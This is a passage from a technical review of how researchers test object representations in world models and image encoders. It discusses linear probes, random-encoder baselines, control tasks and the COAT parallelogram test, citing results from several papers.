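| Cubes | Five coloured cubes on a grid | 20% | Near 100% |
| 3-body physics | Three interacting bodies | 33% | Near 100% |
| Multi-dSprites | Four flat shapes that drift, turn and change size | 25% | About 70% |
| MOVi (simple) | The same five simulated cubes in every video | 20% | About 70% |
| MOVi-A | Simulated objects that differ from video to video | Varies | About 70% |

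The CWM's accuracy rose with the number of training videos, while randomly initialised encoders scored only slightly above chance. Saanum and colleagues suggest that separable objects could emerge in complex scenes too, given enough data. Their results fit this, but at 70% accuracy the classifier still gets three in ten pairs wrong. The MOVi-A result is the hardest to interpret, because the paper doesn't explain what the classifier's labels mean when the objects change between videos.

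The CRL, which has the same kind of loss but is trained only on still frames, scored close to chance. Saanum and colleagues conclude that next-state prediction is crucial. A plausible reason is that objects often move independently, so prediction gets easier when the code for one object doesn't depend on the others. But the CRL also differs from the CWM in using altered copies of the image. If the alterations included shifts or crops, as they often do in this kind of training, the loss would reward a code that ignores the small movements the classifier needs to detect.

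The two auto-encoders make a cleaner comparison because neither uses altered copies. The sequential version separated objects much better. Its score rose steadily with more data on four of the five datasets, while the static version's did so only on Multi-dSprites. But the static version reconstructed new MOVi scenes more faithfully, so its code evidently contained plenty of information about the objects, in a form that the change classifier couldn't use.

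Two of the datasets, cubes and Multi-dSprites, also give the dynamics module an action that helps predict the next change. These actions could have helped the CWM learn which objects to separate. They can't fully explain its high scores, though, because the CWM also scored near 100% on 3-body physics, which has no actions.

As of June 2025, Saanum and colleagues had not posted a revision of their October 2024 paper. The more recent work described below uses different tests, so it is relevant to their conclusions but does not replicate their scores.

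### Do slots improve prediction?

Saanum and colleagues compared the CWM with the contrastive structured world model (CSWM), which has the same loss but divides the scene into slots and predicts how they interact. Both models predicted ten steps ahead, or three in the MOVi videos, without seeing the frames in between. A prediction counted as correct if, among the final frames of 1,000 test trajectories, the right frame had the code closest to the prediction. The CWM did about as well as the CSWM on all five datasets, and sometimes better.

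This measure is somewhat lenient. Each model's predictions are compared with its own codes, so even if a code left out one of five cubes, the other four could be enough to identify the right trajectory. Planning is a harder test, because a robot will fail if it ignores the cube it has to move. In *GOLeWM*, Donninelli and Panizon (2026) trained a world model with both slots and a single vector summarising them, and planned with each in turn. Averaged over four control tasks, planning succeeded 92.9% of the time with the slots and 83.1% with the single vector. LeWorldModel (LeWM), a slot-free model that also learns by predicting its next code, averaged 79.8%. On a task with a robot arm and a cube, planning succeeded 92.0% of the time with the slots and 71.3% with the single vector.

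Pretrained features can also help close such gaps, even without slots. *Better Slots, Better Worlds* (2026) changed the appearance of objects in a block-pushing task and found that LeWM's planning collapsed. DINO-WM, which has no slots but predicts frozen DINOv2 patch features, got only moderately worse, and a slotted model that used the same features did best. The paper attributes most of the robustness to these pretrained features. Saanum and colleagues therefore still seem to be right that slots aren't necessary for predicting motion, but that doesn't mean a single vector is equally good for acting on one object among several.

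### Regressing object properties directly

The change classifier only has to detect that an object changed. A more direct test trains a linear regression to predict each object's position, angle or size from the code of a single frame. The two tests fail on different codes, as the table shows for objects at independent positions a, b and c.

| Code | Change classifier | Linear regression of positions |
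|---|---|---|
| (a, b) | Passes | Recovers both |
| (0.2a + 0.9b, 0.9a + 0.2b) | Passes | Recovers both |
| (a + b, a − b) | Guesses | Recovers both |
| a only | Passes | Recovers a, misses b |
| (a − c, b − c) | Passes | Explains two-thirds of the variance in each |

In the last row, one-step moves of the three objects change the code by (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), ignoring signs. The classifier can always identify which object moved, even though two numbers can't hold three independent positions. Running both tests reveals this problem and also avoids wrongly rejecting the toy code in the third row.

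Racah and Chandar (2020), in *Slot Contrastive Networks*, used regression to predict the coordinates of objects in 20 Atari games. They first joined all of a model's slots into one vector, so the regression did not use the division into slots. They measured R², the share of variance explained on new frames. Their own model and the CSWM both averaged 0.45, compared with 0.84 for a network trained on the true positions and 0.39 for an untrained one. Scores varied widely between games. The CSWM scored 0.82 in Pong, where the motion is easy to predict, and 0.01 in Video Pinball.

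Racah and Chandar also used the regression weights to score, from 0 to 1, how few slots contributed to each object. The CSWM scored 0.304 and their own model only 0.014. Two codes can therefore be equally good for reading out positions but differ greatly in how much they concentrate each object in a few slots.

Donninelli and Panizon recently used linear probes on PushT, a task in which a round pusher has to move a T-shaped block. They sampled 4,000 frames, fitted the probes to the frozen features of 2,800, and tested them on the other 1,200. The table gives the correlation between predicted and true values. The LeWM and DINO-WM figures come from earlier papers.

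| Frozen features | Pusher position | Block position | Block angle |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeWM, no slots | 0.974 | 0.986 | 0.902 |
| DINO-WM, no slots | 0.977 | 0.997 | 0.979 |
| GOLeWM, single vector | 0.983 | 0.992 | 0.850 |
| GOLeWM, all slots joined | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.939 |
| GOLeWM, slot on the pusher | 0.999 | 0.873 | 0.526 |
| GOLeWM, slot on the block | 0.688 | 0.999 | 0.934 |

LeWM is the closest of these models to Saanum and colleagues' CWM, and a linear probe recovers both positions almost perfectly from its single vector, although the scene has only two objects. Angles are harder to recover for all the models except DINO-WM, and the label may be partly responsible. A scalar angle jumps from 360 degrees to 0 as the block completes a turn, even though the image hardly changes. Predicting the sine and cosine of the angle would avoid the jump.

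Donninelli and Panizon conclude from the fifth row that even the pusher's slot carries information about the block. They may be right, but the pusher spends much of its time next to the block, so knowing where one is helps to guess where the other is. A slot that encoded only the pusher would therefore also give a correlation above zero. One could settle this by predicting the block's position from the pusher's true position, then testing whether the slot improves on that prediction.

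A good regression score also doesn't mean that the information is prominent in the code. In the same model, the slot that covers the background accounts for less than 0.01% of the variance across all slots, yet a linear probe on it predicts the block's position with a correlation of 0.884. For the pusher's position, the correlation is 0.676 with a linear probe and 0.966 with a small neural network. This gap may reflect nonlinear coding, but it may also arise because Donninelli and Panizon rescaled the inputs only for the neural network. The linear probe penalizes large weights, which makes faint signals hard to use. Rescaling the inputs for both probes would show how much of the gap is due to nonlinearity.

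### How superposition defeats a linear probe

A linear probe can also fail on a code that is linear. Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, consider codes of the form y = Wz, where z lists the strength of every feature the network can represent and W is a fixed matrix. If there are more features than units, the network has to store them in overlapping directions, called superposition. The features are still represented linearly, but a linear map may not be able to recover them.

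The code (a − c, b − c) works as an example if a, b and c now stand for the strengths of three features, each between 0 and 1, and each image contains at most two of the features. Since at least one strength is zero, the code determines all three. The value of c is the largest of zero, the negative of the first unit's value and the negative of the second unit's value. Adding c to each unit's value gives a and b. For the code (0.1, −0.8), c is 0.8, a is 0.9 and b is 0.

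Choosing the largest of several numbers is a nonlinear step that no linear probe can replace. To read a without interference from b, a linear probe must give the second unit zero weight. But the first unit's value falls whenever c rises, so c still interferes with the reading of a.

Ordinary test data may not reveal the problem. Suppose the training images contain a with b, or b with c, but never a with c. In these images, the first unit equals a whenever a is present, because c is then zero, and it is zero or negative whenever c is present. A probe that checks whether the first unit exceeds 0.5 therefore detects a strong a without error. In a new image with a = 0.9 and c = 0.8, the first unit is only 0.1, so the probe misses a feature that is almost at full strength. The change classifier would not reveal this failure, since it passes on this code.

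The number of units a linear readout needs depends on how many features are active at once. Barin-Pacela and colleagues give an example with a million possible features, 100 of them active at a time, where nonlinear recovery takes about 920 units and linear recovery about 20,000. These figures are rough because they come from scaling laws with the unknown constants set to 1, but they suggest that a network with a few thousand units may have enough for nonlinear recovery and too few for linear recovery.

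In simulations with up to 500 features, Barin-Pacela and colleagues compared a linear probe with sparse coding, which runs a separate search on each input for a small set of features that reproduces its code. On combinations of features left out of training, the linear probe was right 83% of the time and sparse coding 92%. Given the true matrix W, sparse coding reached about 97% even with thousands of features. When it had to learn W with that many features, it got most of the directions wrong and was less accurate than the linear probe. When the two methods classified text from a language model's activations, sparse coding was right 95.8% of the time and the linear probe 95.6%, but that test contained no new combinations.

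Lack of room probably does not explain the CWM's 70% on Multi-dSprites. Four shapes, each with two coordinates, a size and an angle, need about 16 numbers in total, and the code has 50. Lack of room is a more plausible explanation for large pretrained encoders, which have to represent thousands of kinds of object, only a few of which appear in any one image. Superposition may partly explain why a quadratic probe on DINOv2's class token decoded three times as much binding information as a linear one. If a linear probe fails on such an encoder, sparse coding or a nonlinear probe should be tried next and tested on combinations of objects that were not seen in training.

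## Random encoders and other baselines

Saanum and colleagues tested untrained encoders on the change classifier for comparison. These encoders scored above chance, though well below the trained models. They had learned nothing about objects, so part of a probe's score can come from something other than the encoder's training, and on easier tests that part can be almost the whole score.

### Why untrained networks pass probes

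A network with random weights scrambles an image but usually keeps much of the information in it. Suppose the image is a strip of 10 pixels with one bright dot. Multiplying each pixel's value by its place in the strip and summing gives the dot's position, so the position is already a linear function of the pixels. If a random layer mixes the 10 values into 10 others, its weight matrix is almost certainly invertible, so a linear probe can undo the mixing.

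Random layers can also make some features easier for a linear probe to read out. Let p be 1 if a patch is red and q be 1 if it contains a square, with each 0 otherwise. No linear function of p and q equals 1 for a red square and 0 for everything else. Suppose a random layer has a unit that computes 0.5p + 0.8q − 0.6, with arbitrary weights, and replaces negative results with zero. It outputs 0 for a red circle, 0.2 for a blue square and 0.7 for a red square. Doubling this output and subtracting 0.4q gives 1 for a red square and 0 for everything else, so a linear probe can read out a conjunction that the network never learned.

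Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026), in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, state the general result as their Proposition 1. It concerns properties of a scene that vary smoothly enough with the image to be written as a weighted average over an unlimited supply of random features. If a network has enough of these features, then with high probability some linear map recovers all the properties to any desired accuracy, without any training of the network. The proof treats the network's features as a random sample from the supply, so the expected squared error shrinks in proportion to the number of features, as it does with the sample size in an opinion poll. A sufficient number is

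d = kK²R² / (εδ)

where k is the number of properties, K is the largest value a feature can take, R limits how complex each property is as a function of the image, ε is the total squared error allowed and δ is the allowed chance of failure. For 12 positions with K = R = 1, an error of 0.01 per position and a 10% chance of failure, 1,000 features are enough. Doubling R raises the number to 4,000.

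The proposition guarantees only that a suitable linear map exists. A probe still has to learn that map from a limited number of labelled images, and real encoders may have too few features for the proposition to apply.

Kutluozen and colleagues first tested the prediction in a simulation. They drew pairs of random numbers, turned each pair into 256 values with random cosine functions, and passed these values through two versions of a small network, one trained to report the original numbers and one untrained. A linear probe recovered the numbers better from the trained version only when the network was very narrow. By a width of about 100 units, it recovered both numbers almost perfectly from either version. Reverse predictivity, which predicts the features from the scene's properties, still distinguished the two versions at that width.

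### DINOv3 and its untrained copy

To test a real encoder, Kutluozen and colleagues built SVG-World, a set of cartoon scenes with four people and two animals, drawn in two styles. They froze DINOv3 and trained a probe to predict the 12 coordinates of the people and animals from its 768-number class token. The probe was a ridge regression, a linear regression with a penalty on the squared size of its weights. The average R² was 0.88 for the pretrained encoder and 0.33 for the same architecture with random weights. The gap was wider for the animals, which are small (0.87 against 0.17), than for the people (0.89 against 0.41).

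More than half of this gap came from using the same fixed probe penalty for both encoders. When Kutluozen and colleagues instead chose the penalty for each encoder by cross-validation, the pretrained score rose slightly to 0.91 and the random score doubled to 0.66, which cut the gap from 0.55 to 0.25.

The random features had 14 to 29 times less total variance than the pretrained ones, and a ridge penalty is harder on features that vary little. For a single feature with variance v, n training images and a penalty of α, ridge regression multiplies the ordinary regression weight by

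nv / (nv + α)

With 5,000 training images, a penalty of 1 and a variance of 0.001, this factor is 0.83. If the feature fully determines an object's position, the probe's R² is 0.97. Reducing the feature's variance 20-fold lowers the factor to 0.2 and the R² to 0.36, although the feature contains the same information.

The L1 penalty in the change classifier has the same effect on small changes between codes. The CWM's loss pushes the codes of different frames apart, whereas an untrained network's codes can be much closer together. The gap that Saanum and colleagues found between trained and untrained encoders is therefore convincing only if it remains when the penalty is tuned separately for each encoder.

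Longer codes also helped the untrained encoders on SVG-World, as the proposition predicts. With cross-validated penalties, the random version of DINOv3 scored 0.45 with 384 numbers, 0.66 with 768 and 0.74 with 1,024. The pretrained versions scored 0.86, 0.91 and 0.91, so the gap shrank from 0.41 to 0.17. (The larger models are also deeper, so code length may not explain all of this.)

SVG-World is a weak test of whether an encoder represents objects separately, because each person and animal stays in its own lane and can be identified by location alone. Kutluozen and colleagues also made scenes with two cartoon faces that could appear anywhere, and labelled the faces from left to right. No property of either face reached an R² much above 0.45, even with the pretrained encoder. The random encoder did just as well on the faces' positions, sizes and skin colours, and did worse only on details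 of the eyes and mouths. With a single face, those three properties could be decoded from the random encoder with an R² above 0.85. Pretraining therefore made small details easier to decode but didn't help a linear probe match the larger properties to the right face.

### Raw pixels and principal components

Random encoders can lose information that is easy to read from the image itself, so a trained encoder can beat its untrained copy just by losing less. A probe on the raw pixels can check whether this has happened. Kutluozen and colleagues shrank the images to 32 × 32 pixels and ran the same kind of probe on four datasets: SVG-World, dSprites (a single flat shape), 3D Shapes (a solid in a coloured room) and MPI3D (realistic renderings of an object on a robot arm). The table gives the R².

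| Dataset | Pretrained DINOv3 | Random DINOv3 | Raw pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVG-World | 0.91 | 0.66 | 0.995 |
| dSprites | 0.42 | 0.16 | 0.50 |
| 3D Shapes | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.998 |
| MPI3D | 0.85 | 0.61 | 0.64 |

The pretrained encoder beat both baselines only on MPI3D. On SVG-World, a probe on the pixels recovered the positions almost perfectly, so DINOv3's high score shows that it kept most of this information but doesn't show that it made the positions easier to read. The pixel probe had an advantage because it received 3,072 numbers, while the encoder's probe received only 768. Reducing the pixels to their first 768 principal components would make the comparison fairer, but this can drop a small object because principal components keep the directions in which the pixels vary most. A random linear projection to 768 numbers doesn't have this bias, so it is a useful second check.

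A random encoder can also make a property easier to read than it is in the raw input. Gomezjurado Gonzalez (2026), in *The Long Delay to Arithmetic Generalization*, trained a transformer to read the digits of a whole number and output half the number if it was even, or three times the number plus one if it was odd. A linear probe could read the number's remainder after division by 16 perfectly from the raw digits, the untrained encoder and the trained encoder. For the leading digit of the answer, which depends on a combination of input digits, the probe was right 61% of the time from the raw digits, 85% from the untrained encoder and 99.5% from the trained one. The random layers had evidently created useful combinations of digits, like the arbitrary unit that helped to detect red squares. Someone who compared the trained encoder only with the raw digits would have credited training with an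 improvement that came largely from the architecture.

### Running the comparison

A fair random-encoder baseline for an object probe can follow these steps:

1. Build the untrained copy with the same architecture and image preprocessing, and read the same output of the same layer, so that both codes have the same number of dimensions.
2. Choose how to randomise the weights. Default initialisation shows what the network was like before training. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) instead describes redrawing each weight matrix at random with the mean and variance of the trained one, which keeps the scale of the trained weights.
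3. Keep the copy from learning anything about the test images. Some networks, such as ResNet-50, rescale their activations with averages recorded during training, which an untrained copy doesn't have. Kutluozen and colleagues left these settings at their initial values, because computing them from the evaluation images would have given the copy information about the data.
4. Normalise both sets of features in the same way, using only the training images.
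5. Train the probes on the same scenes and labels, and tune the penalty, learning rate and stopping time separately for each encoder. If the best penalty is at the edge of the range, widen the range.
6. Repeat with several random copies and several amounts of labelled data.

Step 5 is still necessary after normalising each dimension of the code. On dSprites, most of the variance in random DINOv3's features lies along one or two directions, so many of its 768 numbers tend to rise and fall together. Information about an object can be contained in small differences between these numbers, which remain small after every dimension has been rescaled.

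*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) turns the comparison into a significance test. (The title refers to a neuroscience study in which a standard analysis seemed to find emotional responses in a dead fish.) Run the whole analysis on B random copies and count how many score at least as high as the trained network. Then

p = (1 + number of such copies) / (B + 1)

Kutluozen and colleagues used five random copies for their main model. With five copies, p can't fall below 1/6, or 0.17, however much better the trained encoder scores. With 20, it can reach 0.048. Running 20 copies is practical for most frozen encoders. DINOv3, for example, processes about 1,100 images a second on a modern GPU, so 20 copies would take about three minutes for 10,000 images. A low p-value shows only that the trained network is unusual among random ones, so a study also needs to report the difference in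 scores, if possible for several trained networks, since training runs vary as well.

Other kinds of randomisation are useful for narrower questions. Reinitialising only some of a network's layers can show which ones matter for the score. Randomly rotating a trained code takes little compute and tests whether a change classifier relied on the individual units, as it did on the slotted toy code. If it did, its score falls after the rotation. A ridge probe can't show this because its score is the same before and after a rotation.

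### Learning curves

With enough labelled data, a probe can make up for much of what an untrained encoder lacks. Gomezjurado Gonzalez froze a trained encoder and an untrained one, then trained a new decoder on each to do the whole arithmetic task. With 1,000 training numbers, the decoder reached 96% accuracy on the trained encoder and 27% on the untrained one. With 50,000, both decoders exceeded 99%, and the one on the untrained encoder did so sooner. The trained encoder was at a slight disadvantage in the second case because it had learned from shorter numbers. An experiment with only the larger dataset would have suggested that training the encoder made no difference.

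*Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does* (2018) found that probes for grammatical labels did well on untrained language encoders when the probes were trained on plenty of examples. With fewer examples, performance fell much more on the untrained encoders than on the trained ones. The paper suggests that a probe with enough data can identify neighbouring words from the untrained encoder's output and memorise which labels go with them. An object probe could similarly memorise how each object looks in each position.

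A reasonable curve for an object probe would use 100, 300, 1,000, 3,000 and 10,000 labelled scenes, with the penalty retuned at each size. If the probe does better on the trained encoder than on the random one at 100 scenes but equally well on both at 10,000, training made the objects easier to read but wasn't needed to preserve them. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) reduces this kind of curve to one number, the bits needed to send the labels to someone who already has the features. One way to calculate it is to train the probe on growing portions of the data and add up its losses on each new portion. This total is higher when the probe needs many examples.

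### Probe capacity, shuffled labels and control tasks

A large probe may learn a task by itself instead of reading the answer from the code. The simplest check is to shuffle the labels of the training images. *Mechanisms of Non-Monotonic Scaling in Vision Transformers* (2025) did this for linear probes on 1,000 image classes, and accuracy on the test images fell to between 0.02% and 0.20%, close to the 0.1% expected from guessing. This control can't rule out spurious correlations, though the paper cites it as evidence that its probes don't exploit them. If a probe recognised cows by the grass around them, shuffling would also break the link between the label and the grass, and accuracy would still fall to chance. A score well above chance would reveal a fault in the evaluation, such as testing the probe on its own training images.

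Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a more demanding version for language models. They gave each word in the vocabulary a random label that stayed the same wherever the word occurred, so a probe can learn the labels only by recognising each word and memorising its label. They define a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on this control task. The table gives their results for labelling parts of speech, such as nouns and verbs.

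| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large nonlinear probe gained almost nothing on the real task but was much better at memorising. Using fewer hidden units, fewer training examples or a penalty on the weights could each make nonlinear probes more selective. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a probe during training, usually didn't.

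Selectivity can also distinguish encoders that get nearly the same score. With a linear probe, the second layer of the trained language model ELMo scored 96.6% with a selectivity of 31.4, while an untrained network running on ELMo's word vectors scored 96.3% with a selectivity of 20.6. Hewitt and Liang conclude that the probe relied more on the identity of individual words when applied to the untrained network.

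A control task for objects could give each of the 64 combinations of colour and shape in the ColorShape dataset a random label that stays the same in every image. However, it would share a flaw that critics identified in Hewitt and Liang's original control task. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) points out that the best model for a control task is a pure memoriser. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption that a representation can't help with random labels. Its own probe, which works by prompting a language model, scored 74.5% on the control task and so looked unselective, although other experiments in the paper suggested otherwise. The objection is serious for object probes, because a code that marks every red square distinctly is a good code for objects, and the same property makes the control task easy. Testing on combinations left out of training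 is a better safeguard against memorisation.

The smallest probe isn't always the right choice, because a linear probe on DINOv2's class token missed most of the binding information that a quadratic probe decoded. It is safer to run both a small and a larger probe on the trained and untrained encoders and check whether the trained encoder's advantage holds for each.

Position needs its own control, because a patch's place in the image is often enough to guess its label. *From Edges to Depth* (2026) used probes to predict distance from a vision transformer's features. The average error was 0.0875 with pretrained weights, only about 18% lower than the error of about 0.107 with random weights. The paper attributes the random network's success to simple correlations between position and depth. For example, the lower part of a photograph usually shows what is closest to the camera.

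*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses a control that could be adapted to images. Its probes predict which hidden states from a language model's written reasoning recover the correct answer. States from early in the reasoning recover it more often, so the control shuffles the real labels only among states at the same position. A probe trained on the shuffled labels can use position but nothing else. All 50 main probes beat their controls. The equivalent for images is to shuffle the labels only among scenes in which the object is in the same place.

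### What each baseline rules out

| Baseline | What beating it rules out | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing, or always giving the most common label | Uneven labels as the whole explanation | Shortcuts, and information already easy to read from the image |
| Position, context or feature totals alone | That particular shortcut | Other shortcuts |
| Raw pixels | That the image was just as easy to read | Whether random layers would have helped as much |
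| Principal components of the pixels | That a simple summary of the same length would do as well | Whether the summary dropped small objects |
| Random encoder | Architecture and code length as the whole explanation | Whether each object has its own part of the code, and whether the model uses it |
| Shuffled labels | Some faults in the evaluation | Shortcuts and probe capacity |
| Control task | Memorisation of recurring items as the whole explanation | Whether training made the property easier to read |

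The baseline for guessing depends on how often each label occurs. If the red cube moves in 60% of the test pairs, a change classifier that always predicts "red cube" is right 60% of the time, even with five cubes in the scene. Balancing the labels, or averaging the accuracy over the five cubes, lowers this to 20%.

### When trained and untrained networks tie

Training can improve a network even when probes score about the same on the trained network and an untrained copy. *Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery* (2025) probed a network that designs molecules and found that every chemical property could be decoded almost as well from an untrained copy. For drug-likeness, the R² was 0.586 with training and 0.581 without. Yet only the trained network could generate good molecules, so the paper concludes that this family of probes is insensitive to what training accomplished.

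Trained and random networks can score similarly on one measure and differently on another. Researchers often analyse language models with sparse autoencoders, which describe a model's activity as a small number of active features from a large dictionary. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* scored these features by how accurately written descriptions predicted when they would be active, and the scores were similar for trained and randomised models. By contrast, *SAEBench* (2025) found that ordinary probes were 94% accurate on a trained model and 84% on a random one, and that most of its measures based on labelled data also distinguished the two. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) randomised part of the autoencoder instead of the model, and probes that used its five best features did only 3% to 8% worse than with a fully trained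 autoencoder. An object test that has its own trainable component should also include this kind of check.

An untrained network's score often comes from its input. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, a linear probe predicted the latitude and longitude of places from a language model's word vectors with an R² of about 0.45, before any of the model's layers had processed them. Randomised layers lowered this to about 0.38, and trained layers raised it slightly. In the same paper, probes for whether a film review was positive did better than guessing at every layer of the language model BERT, but they did not differ significantly from probes on 100 randomised copies at any layer.

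If the trained and untrained encoders both score near the maximum on an object probe, the test is too easy, and using smaller objects, more objects per scene or fewer labels may reveal a difference between them. If both score near chance, the information may be missing or the probe may be unable to extract it, so researchers should try a nonlinear probe or a different encoder output before concluding that the information is missing.

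## Testing the geometry of the code beyond decoding accuracy

A probe can be perfectly accurate without showing how the code arranges the objects. Two objects may have their own directions or share most of their units. Together they may account for nearly all of the code's variation or almost none.

### Changes that cluster by object and by action

Saanum and colleagues examined how much the objects overlap in their CWM and in the slotted CSWM. They took 300 pairs of frames from the cubes and Multi-dSprites datasets. In each pair, one object changed in one way, and they computed the absolute change |Δ| that the change classifier uses. They compared every pair of these changes by cosine similarity, which is 1 if two changes affect the units in the same proportions and 0 if they have no units in common.

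When they sorted the similarities by object, both models showed five clusters for the five cubes and four for the four sprites, although the sprite clusters were fainter in the CWM. Sorting by action, such as a push along one axis or a rotation, also produced clusters, but these were stronger in the CWM. Shrinking the heart and shrinking the square therefore alter some of the same units in the CWM, even though a classifier can usually identify which of them shrank.

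Part of the difference between the two models comes from the measure. Suppose a slotted model represents a push the same way for every cube. Pushing the red cube changes the joined slots by (δ, 0) and pushing the blue one changes them by (0, δ), so the similarity between the two changes is 0. In a distributed code, taking absolute values raises the similarity. Two unrelated changes spread over many units with normally distributed values have a similarity of about 0.64 after this step. A fair baseline is the similarity between changes that share neither object nor action.

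Objects can also share units without sharing directions. In the toy code (a + b, a − b), the changes for the two objects are (1, 1) and (1, −1). Their similarity is 1 when computed on absolute values, but 0 when the signs are kept, because they are perpendicular. To test whether objects share directions, one can collect the signed changes for each object and measure the angles between the spaces these changes span.

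To test whether the CWM and the CSWM represent the same scenes as similar, Saanum and colleagues computed the distance between the codes of every pair of scenes in each model, then correlated the two sets of distances. The correlation rose with the amount of training data, to about 0.8 on average, while an auto-encoder's correlation with the CSWM stayed much lower. This shows that the CWM arranges whole scenes much as a slotted model does, but it is weak evidence that the CWM represents objects separately. The code (a + b, a − b), which mixes two objects, would have a correlation of exactly 1 with the slotted code (a, b), since one is a rotated and enlarged version of the other.

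### Does sharing help generalisation?

Saanum and colleagues suggest that overlap could be an advantage. If shrinking changes the code in a similar way whichever object shrinks, what a model learns about the heart shrinking partly applies to the square. The model might then need fewer examples of each object.

Their data are compatible with this but don't test it. The CWM matched the CSWM at prediction, but the two models differ in more than the overlap of their codes. The CSWM can transfer what it learns across slots because it applies the same weights to each one. A direct test would leave one combination out of training, for example by never rotating the heart, and check whether models with more overlap in their codes predict that rotation better.

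### The parallelogram test

Xie, Morcos and colleagues (2022), in *COAT*, proposed a test that works on slotted and slot-free codes alike (the name stands for Compositional Object Algebra Test). Take a scene A and add two blue cubes to get scene B. Then take another scene, C, and add the same cubes in the same places to get D. If the code treats a scene as a sum of objects, the step from A to B equals the step from C to D, and the four codes form a parallelogram:

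z_B − z_A + z_C = z_D

The test requires no probe, no decoder and no labels for the objects' properties. It also works for movements. In the table, the steps from A to B and from C to D both move the first object from position 3 to position 4.

| Scene | Positions a, b | Code (a + b, a − b) | Code (a, b, ab) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3, 1 | (4, 2) | (3, 1, 3) |
| B | 4, 1 | (5, 3) | (4, 1, 4) |
| C | 3, 6 | (9, −3) | (3, 6, 18) |
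| D | 4, 6 | (10, −2) | (4, 6, 24) |
| B − A + C | | (10, −2) | (4, 6, 19) |

The code (a + b, a − b) passes the parallelogram test exactly, although it fails the change classifier. Xie and colleagues show that if a code satisfies the equation, so does any full-rank linear mixture of it. In their check, a plain list of every object's attributes and a random linear mixture of that list both got perfect scores. The code (a, b, ab) misses D by 5, even though a linear probe can read both positions from it. The test therefore detects interactions between objects that a linear probe misses.

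### Wrong answers, occlusion and the correction for chance

An encoder that gave every scene the same code would satisfy the equation, as would one that stored only a and ignored the second object. Xie and colleagues therefore compare D with several wrong answers, called hard negatives, which they make by dropping or replacing one object in D or by changing one object's colour, material, shape or size. To pass, B − A + C must be closer to D than to the wrong answer significantly more than half the time. With 1,600 test cases and their significance level of 0.005, about 53% is enough, so the threshold is low.

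Another wrong answer comes from doing the same sum on the images, pixel by pixel. If the added cubes cover only empty floor in both scenes, this sum is almost identical to D, so the raw pixels already pass the test. But if a new cube stands on empty floor in B and hides a sphere in D, the pixel sum shows a blend of cube and sphere. Xie and colleagues therefore selected test cases with strong occlusion from 100,000 scenes.

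Codes also differ in scale. If an encoder squeezes all its codes into a small region, every error will be small. The score corrects for this by dividing the error L for the true D by the average error for random scenes D̂:

COAT = 1 − L(A, B, C, D) / average of L(A, B, C, D̂)

If B − A + C is 2 units from D and 8 units on average from random scenes, the code scores 0.75. L can be the distance between B − A + C and D, or the angle between the step from A to B and the step from C to D. The angle is more lenient because the steps only have to point in the same direction, not be the same length.

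COAT's wrong answers also don't test whether a code records which properties belong to the same object. A code that stored only totals, such as the number of red things or the number of cubes, would satisfy the parallelogram exactly and still change with every edit to an object in D. Adding wrong answers in which two objects swap colours would test this binding.

### COAT results for slotted and slot-free models

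Xie and colleagues ran the test on scenes of simple solids with coloured backgrounds. The table gives scores out of 100 on the occluded scenes. A model gets no score if it fails any of the comparisons against wrong answers.

| Code | Slots | Length version | Angle version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw pixels | No | 75.5 | 36.3 |
| Slot Attention | Yes | 48.6 | 21.5 |
| Slot Attention, duplicate slots removed | Yes | 60.7 | 31.2 |
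| Slot Attention, duplicate and invisible slots removed | Yes | 77.1 | 43.1 |
| IODINE, an older slot model | Yes | 47.5 | 16.3 |
| Auto-encoder | No | Failed | Failed |
| β-TC-VAE, an auto-encoder that favours independent units | No | Failed | Failed |
| MoCo v2, trained to match altered copies of an image | No | Failed | 14.1 |

Slot Attention segments these scenes almost perfectly, yet its slots scored below the raw pixels. It often assigned two slots to one object, and it left different residues in its unused slots from one scene to the next. Its slots outscored the pixels only after Xie and colleagues used the trained decoder to find and standardise the unused ones. Even then, the pixels scored higher on scenes without occlusion, at 97.2 against 83.8 for the slots.

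The test also somewhat favored the slotted models. Slots come out in any order, so Xie and colleagues chose the matching across the four scenes that gave the smallest parallelogram error, which is the quantity the test measures. Slot-free codes have no slots to reorder, so their error cannot be reduced this way.

The slot-free models did badly, but all of them learned from still images, so the results don't conflict with the finding that next-state prediction makes objects easier to separate. Running COAT on the CWM would be a useful next step.

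### Building a scene's code from object vectors

COAT tests whether one change has the same effect in two scenes. One can also test directly whether a scene's code is a combination of vectors for its parts. *Measuring Compositionality in Representation Learning* (Andreas, 2019) fits one vector to each part, combines these vectors by a chosen rule such as addition, and measures how far the results are from the actual codes. The rule has to be restricted in advance because, as Andreas proves, some rule always gives a perfect fit if every input has its own description in terms of parts.

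The choice of rule can change the ranking of models. When Xie and colleagues let a transformer learn the rule, Slot Attention had an average error of 5.8 and one of the slot-free auto-encoders had an error of 2.2. The errors varied a lot between training runs, however. That kind of auto-encoder had failed under COAT, which allows only addition and subtraction.

Uselis, Koishigarina and Oh (2026), in *How can embedding models bind concepts?*, tested how well adding object vectors reproduces a pretrained encoder's code for a scene. They computed the vector for an object in a given position by averaging the codes of all scenes with that object there. They then added the vectors for a scene's two objects and compared the sum with the scene's real code. The table shows the results for scenes of two rendered animals.

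| Encoder | Variance explained by the sum | Nearest real scene is the right one | Linear probe on the sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 84% | 93% | 98% |
| DINOv2 | 86% | 86% | 98% |
| Untrained encoder | 53% | 25% | 90% |

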